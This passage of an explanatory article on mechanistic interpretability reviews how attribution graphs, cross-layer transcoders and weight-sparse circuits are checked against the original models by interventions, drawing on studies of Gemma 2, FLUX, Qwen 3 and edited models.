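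Real errors are probably more spread out than this. Ameisen and colleagues published scatter plots for three prompts, and relatively few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect. But a graph has so many pairs that even a small fraction could include a path someone wants to write about. It would be more useful for people reading graphs to know what share of the strongest predicted effects were real.

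The test was also lenient in some ways. It ignored signs, so an edge that excites its target in the graph would have passed even if the source inhibits the target in the original network. Each intervention covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some targets must have received only a direct effect, which is nearly guaranteed to match the graph when attention is frozen. Reporting the correlation separately for pairs connected only through other features would show how much these direct effects raised the overall correlation.

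### How the two models drift apart

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. They made the same change at one token position in both models, with attention frozen in both, and recorded how the activations changed at each later layer. With $v$ for the change in the original and $\hat v$ for the change in the local replacement model, they calculated

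$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{v\cdot\hat v}{\|v\|\,\|\hat v\|}, \qquad \text{normalised squared error} = \frac{\|v-\hat v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when both changes point in the same direction, whatever their size. The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a model that predicts no change.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. For example, you would get these values if the original's activation moved by 5 along one direction and 0 along another, while the local replacement model predicted 4 and 3. The cosine similarity would be 20/25 = 0.8 and the error (1² + 3²)/25 = 0.4. A claim about the first direction would be roughly right, but the predicted effect along the second wouldn't occur in the original.

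As the discrepancies compound over later layers, the predicted direction gets gradually worse and the predicted size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause the errors in size, since the original network keeps rescaling its activations after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Single-layer transcoders were closer to the original in size one layer after the change, but their errors grew slightly faster.

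Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately than smaller ones, but they seemed slightly worse on direction and were clearly worse on size.

The cosine similarity in the next layer was between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on what the researchers changed. They tried changes along random directions, changes along the directions that CLT features read, and changes to an earlier feature. They consider changing an earlier feature the closest to what happens on ordinary text, because a random direction may hardly matter to the network, and the CLT is especially sensitive to the directions its features read.

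Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures seem at odds with the successful case studies. The difference may be partly because the case studies mostly test whether a group of features becomes more or less active. A prediction can be right about that but wrong about the size of the change and about many individual features. A claim that one feature affects another a layer or two later is therefore much more likely to hold than an account of ten successive steps.

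### Removing features from an image generator

*DifFRACT* contains a similar test for FLUX.1[schnell], an open model that produces an image in four denoising steps. FLUX processes image and text in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains one feature in one stream at one step, rather than the finished image.

For each graph, the researchers selected the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They removed each feature in turn by subtracting its contribution from the MLP output, and measured how the input to each of the other 29 changed. The rest of the original model ran normally, so attention could respond to the change.

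They used this method on 30 graphs to compare graph sizes. The correlation with the predicted effects averaged 0.658 when they built each graph with 500 backward passes and 0.691 with 1,500. Tripling the computation made the graphs about twice as large but only slightly more accurate, so most of the remaining disagreement probably doesn't come from features that a bigger graph would include.

These values are close to the 0.72 from the language model, although the tests aren't directly comparable. *DifFRACT* also uses absolute values, so it has the same problem with signs. In at least half of the 870 ordered pairs in each graph, the first feature can't affect the second, for example because it comes later. The graph and the experiment necessarily agree on those pairs, which would raise the correlation unless the researchers left them out.

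The full validation set has 86 graphs, 51 for image features and 35 for text features. These are the graphs from the researchers' case studies, so they aren't an independent sample. The pairs within each graph are a fairer selection because the influence ranking determined which ones to test, so nobody could pick the ones that worked.

Even a correct graph may cover only part of the computation. In the pruned graphs for text features, other features accounted for 84% of the target's input, not counting a constant part that stays the same whatever the model is given. For image features, other features accounted for 46% and error nodes for another 30%.

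The researchers also tested some claims by generating images and having people label them without knowing which intervention had produced each one. One claim, taken from a graph, was that a feature active on the word "dog" suppresses cat features. Another was that FLUX relies on the text mainly in its early denoising steps. Each row below covers 36 images.

| Intervention | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
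| Cat features × −30, in the first two steps | A cat | The cat disappears in 72% of images |
| Cat features × −30, in the last two steps | A cat | The cat never disappears |
| Cat-suppressing feature × −60 | A dog | No cat appears |
| Dog features × −60 | A dog | A cat appears in one image |
| Dog features × −20 and cat-suppressing feature × −30 | A dog | A cat appears in 36% of images |

The third row is also a correct prediction, because the graph implies that inverting one suppressor won't turn a dog into a cat while the dog features are still active. The last row supports the claim about suppression, though the researchers note that it also used a different strength from the rows above. All of these factors are extreme. The layer containing the changed feature also runs through its transcoder during the test, so the model being tested is not quite the original.

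Another experiment compared the graph with simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX often draws a stop sign in red even when prompted for a white one. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature together with three others, which they either took from the graph or chose because they tend to be active at the same time as the "red" feature. The requested colour appeared in 82.1% of 240 images when the three features came from the graph and in 76.7% when they didn't, a difference that isn't statistically significant. But suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%.

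If intervening on features picked without the graph works nearly as well as intervening on features picked with it, successful interventions show that the features matter, but they are weak evidence that the graph connects those features correctly.

### Swapping one fact for another, thousands of times

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports the largest set of interventions. It extends the Dallas experiment to all 50 US states and three other kinds of question, using Gemma 2 2B. The method checks each feature on a few extra prompts and uses fixed rules to sort the features into labelled groups.

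For every ordered pair, they suppressed the groups for one answer and amplified the groups for the other. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. As a control, they repeated the swaps with random features outside the labelled groups, using the same number of features in each layer as in the original swaps.

| Question | Ordered pairs | Success with labelled groups | Success with random groups |
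|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random groups are an important control. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments with sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing a network's activations. Autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. But in Birardi and Paulo's test, random features almost always failed. The most influential features in the graph, chosen regardless of their labels, also almost always failed, with success rates of 4.2% for capitals and 4.4% for authors.

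The high success rates still don't show that the graphs were right about the steps. For the capitals, the researchers could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these, and they counted a pair as a success if any of the seven options worked. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" should make the model output "Austin" whether or not it normally uses Texas as an intermediate step. If the default factor of 20 failed, the researchers also searched for a better strength, though they did a similar search for the random groups.

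Birardi and Paulo released the results of all 44,596 runs, so someone could calculate how often changing only the state features was enough. That success rate would test the two-step explanation more directly. Attention was free to change in these experiments, so it would also reflect any disruption that the frozen-attention tests leave out.

### Planning to say "accountant"

A path in an attribution graph can be real without affecting the model's answer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports an example from a study of planning in Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

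They say that a model plans a word only if it has an internal representation of that word that meets two conditions:

- The representation causes the model to write the word at a later position.
- It also causes the model to write something beforehand that fits the word.

Birardi and Paulo's short summary of this work leaves out the second condition, which is harder to meet. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already have active "Austin" features that later make it say "Austin". Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this is planning only if those features also help cause the "is" in between, which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

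The main test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to produce "a" or "an" before the noun. The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always produced "a". The graphs contained features for the planned noun that fed into features for the article.

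Hanna and Ameisen tested this path by setting the planning features to zero on prompts where a model had predicted the correct article, and multiplying them by five where it had predicted the wrong one. When the correct article was "an", removing the features made it less likely to be predicted, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a".

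The interventions support the claim that the planned noun determined the article for nouns that take "an", but not for nouns that take "a". This may be because the models tend to write "a" unless a planned noun changes it to "an". The graphs had roughly as many planning features for both groups of nouns, so reading a single graph from each could suggest that the noun determined the article in both.

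Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the planning features acted through the article features. The "accountant" features might instead have promoted "an" directly. So they boosted the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much smaller, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. Boosting random features didn't improve the models' choices either.

Even a well-tested mechanism in one model may be missing from another. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhyme before starting the line. When the Qwen models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

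### How much of a graph leads back to the prompt?

Interventions take time, so researchers also use the replacement and completeness scores to judge a graph. Both can be written in terms of influence. Let $I_n$ be a node's influence on the output, with $I_n=1$ for the output itself, and let $\varepsilon_n$ be the share of the node's input that comes from error nodes. Then

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{input tokens}} I_n, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n I_n\,(1-\varepsilon_n)}{\sum_n I_n}$$

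where the sums for completeness run over the features and the output. Replacement therefore depends on whole paths back to the prompt, while completeness is an average over the individual steps.

Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through three features to the output, and each feature and the output get 20% of their input from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, because the non-error shares multiply along the chain. If the first feature's error share rises to 50%, completeness falls to 0.75 and replacement to 0.26.

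Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have an advantage here because their paths are shorter. On the patent-style prompt that Ameisen and colleagues scored, single-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.78, almost as high as the CLT's, but their replacement score was only 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the CLT.

Higher completeness and replacement scores don't necessarily lead to more successful interventions. Both scores count features left out of a simplified diagram as errors. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's automatic groups contained 458 features and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A person's groups for the same prompt contained 21 features and scored 0.70 and 0.30. When the researchers tried to make the model answer "Austin" for each of the other 49 states, they succeeded 40 times with the automatic groups for Texas and 38 times with the human ones.

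### An old transcoder on an edited model

The scores are more useful as a warning that a transcoder no longer fits the model. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, changed individual facts in Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT, an editing method that alters weights in several layers. In their main example, the edited model outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They then drew graphs of the edited model with a CLT trained on the original model's activations.

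Across 20 single edits, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Drops also appeared on rephrased questions about the same fact. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects.

This could easily mislead someone who had tested the CLT on ordinary text and found that it still worked. The local replacement model would still match the edited network's answer exactly, and the features would keep their old labels even if they now did something different. A malware analyst using notes on an earlier version of a program would have a similar problem, because the notes might be accurate except for the function the developer had changed.

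Fine-tuning the CLT on the edited model's activations didn't restore the replacement score, possibly because Friedman and Song trained it for only 100 steps and on general encyclopedia text, which would rarely involve the edited fact. They kept the old CLT for the rest of their work because changing it would have broken the link between its features and their published descriptions.

Friedman and Song compared graphs from before and after an edit to find the features related to the edited fact. Many of the results look sensible. In the Eiffel Tower example, features for the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared, and features for Italy and ancient Rome appeared. But across 500 edits, an average of about 94% of the features in the post-edit graph counted as new, far too many to be about one fact. Friedman and Song then used prompts about unedited facts to measure how much activations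 changed in general, and only 14% of the features changed by more than this baseline. Some of the top features also recurred in a dozen unrelated edits and had no clear meaning, so they may reflect the editing method itself.

Friedman and Song then tested groups of these features by changing them in the unedited model. Activating the top 5% of the features that had appeared raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for as many features chosen by influence alone. Suppressing features that had disappeared lowered the old answer's logit about as much as suppressing high-influence features.

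These interventions are good evidence of what the features do in the unedited model, but someone would have to intervene on the edited model to test whether it uses the same features to answer "Rome". The same caution applies when researchers study a fine-tuned model with a transcoder trained on the previous version.

### Circuits made of the model's own weights

Researchers may be able to avoid the reconstruction. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI that are easier to read in their original form. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron has few connections and an edge in a circuit is an actual weight in the model.

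The models were trained on Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task. It removed a node by fixing its activation at the average over the training data, a method called mean ablation.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

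Gao and colleagues then found that the model could still do the task when they fixed every node outside a circuit at its average, but did much worse when they removed only the circuit's nodes. The first result is partly guaranteed because the algorithm chose the nodes to pass that test, so the second is better evidence that the model relies on them. At the same level of task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

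The best evidence comes from a mistake that researchers predicted from one circuit. The model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. Based on the circuit, it estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so more text should dilute the signal and make a nested list look flat. When the researchers gave the complete model longer lists, it began closing nested lists incorrectly. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake.

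This prediction could have been wrong, since nothing in the pruning algorithm favors circuits that fail on long lists. Testing it required only a different input, with no artificial activations. Researchers could test an attribution graph the same way, by using its explanation to predict which new prompts the original model will get wrong.

Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, though, and Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied closely. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making the circuits harder to understand.

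Researchers have started training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. During training, they swap activations between the models at individual layers and penalise any difference from the ordinary model's output. This is closer to an intervention than matching activations alone, but the sparse model is a reconstruction of the ordinary one, so a circuit found in it would still need testing in the ordinary model.
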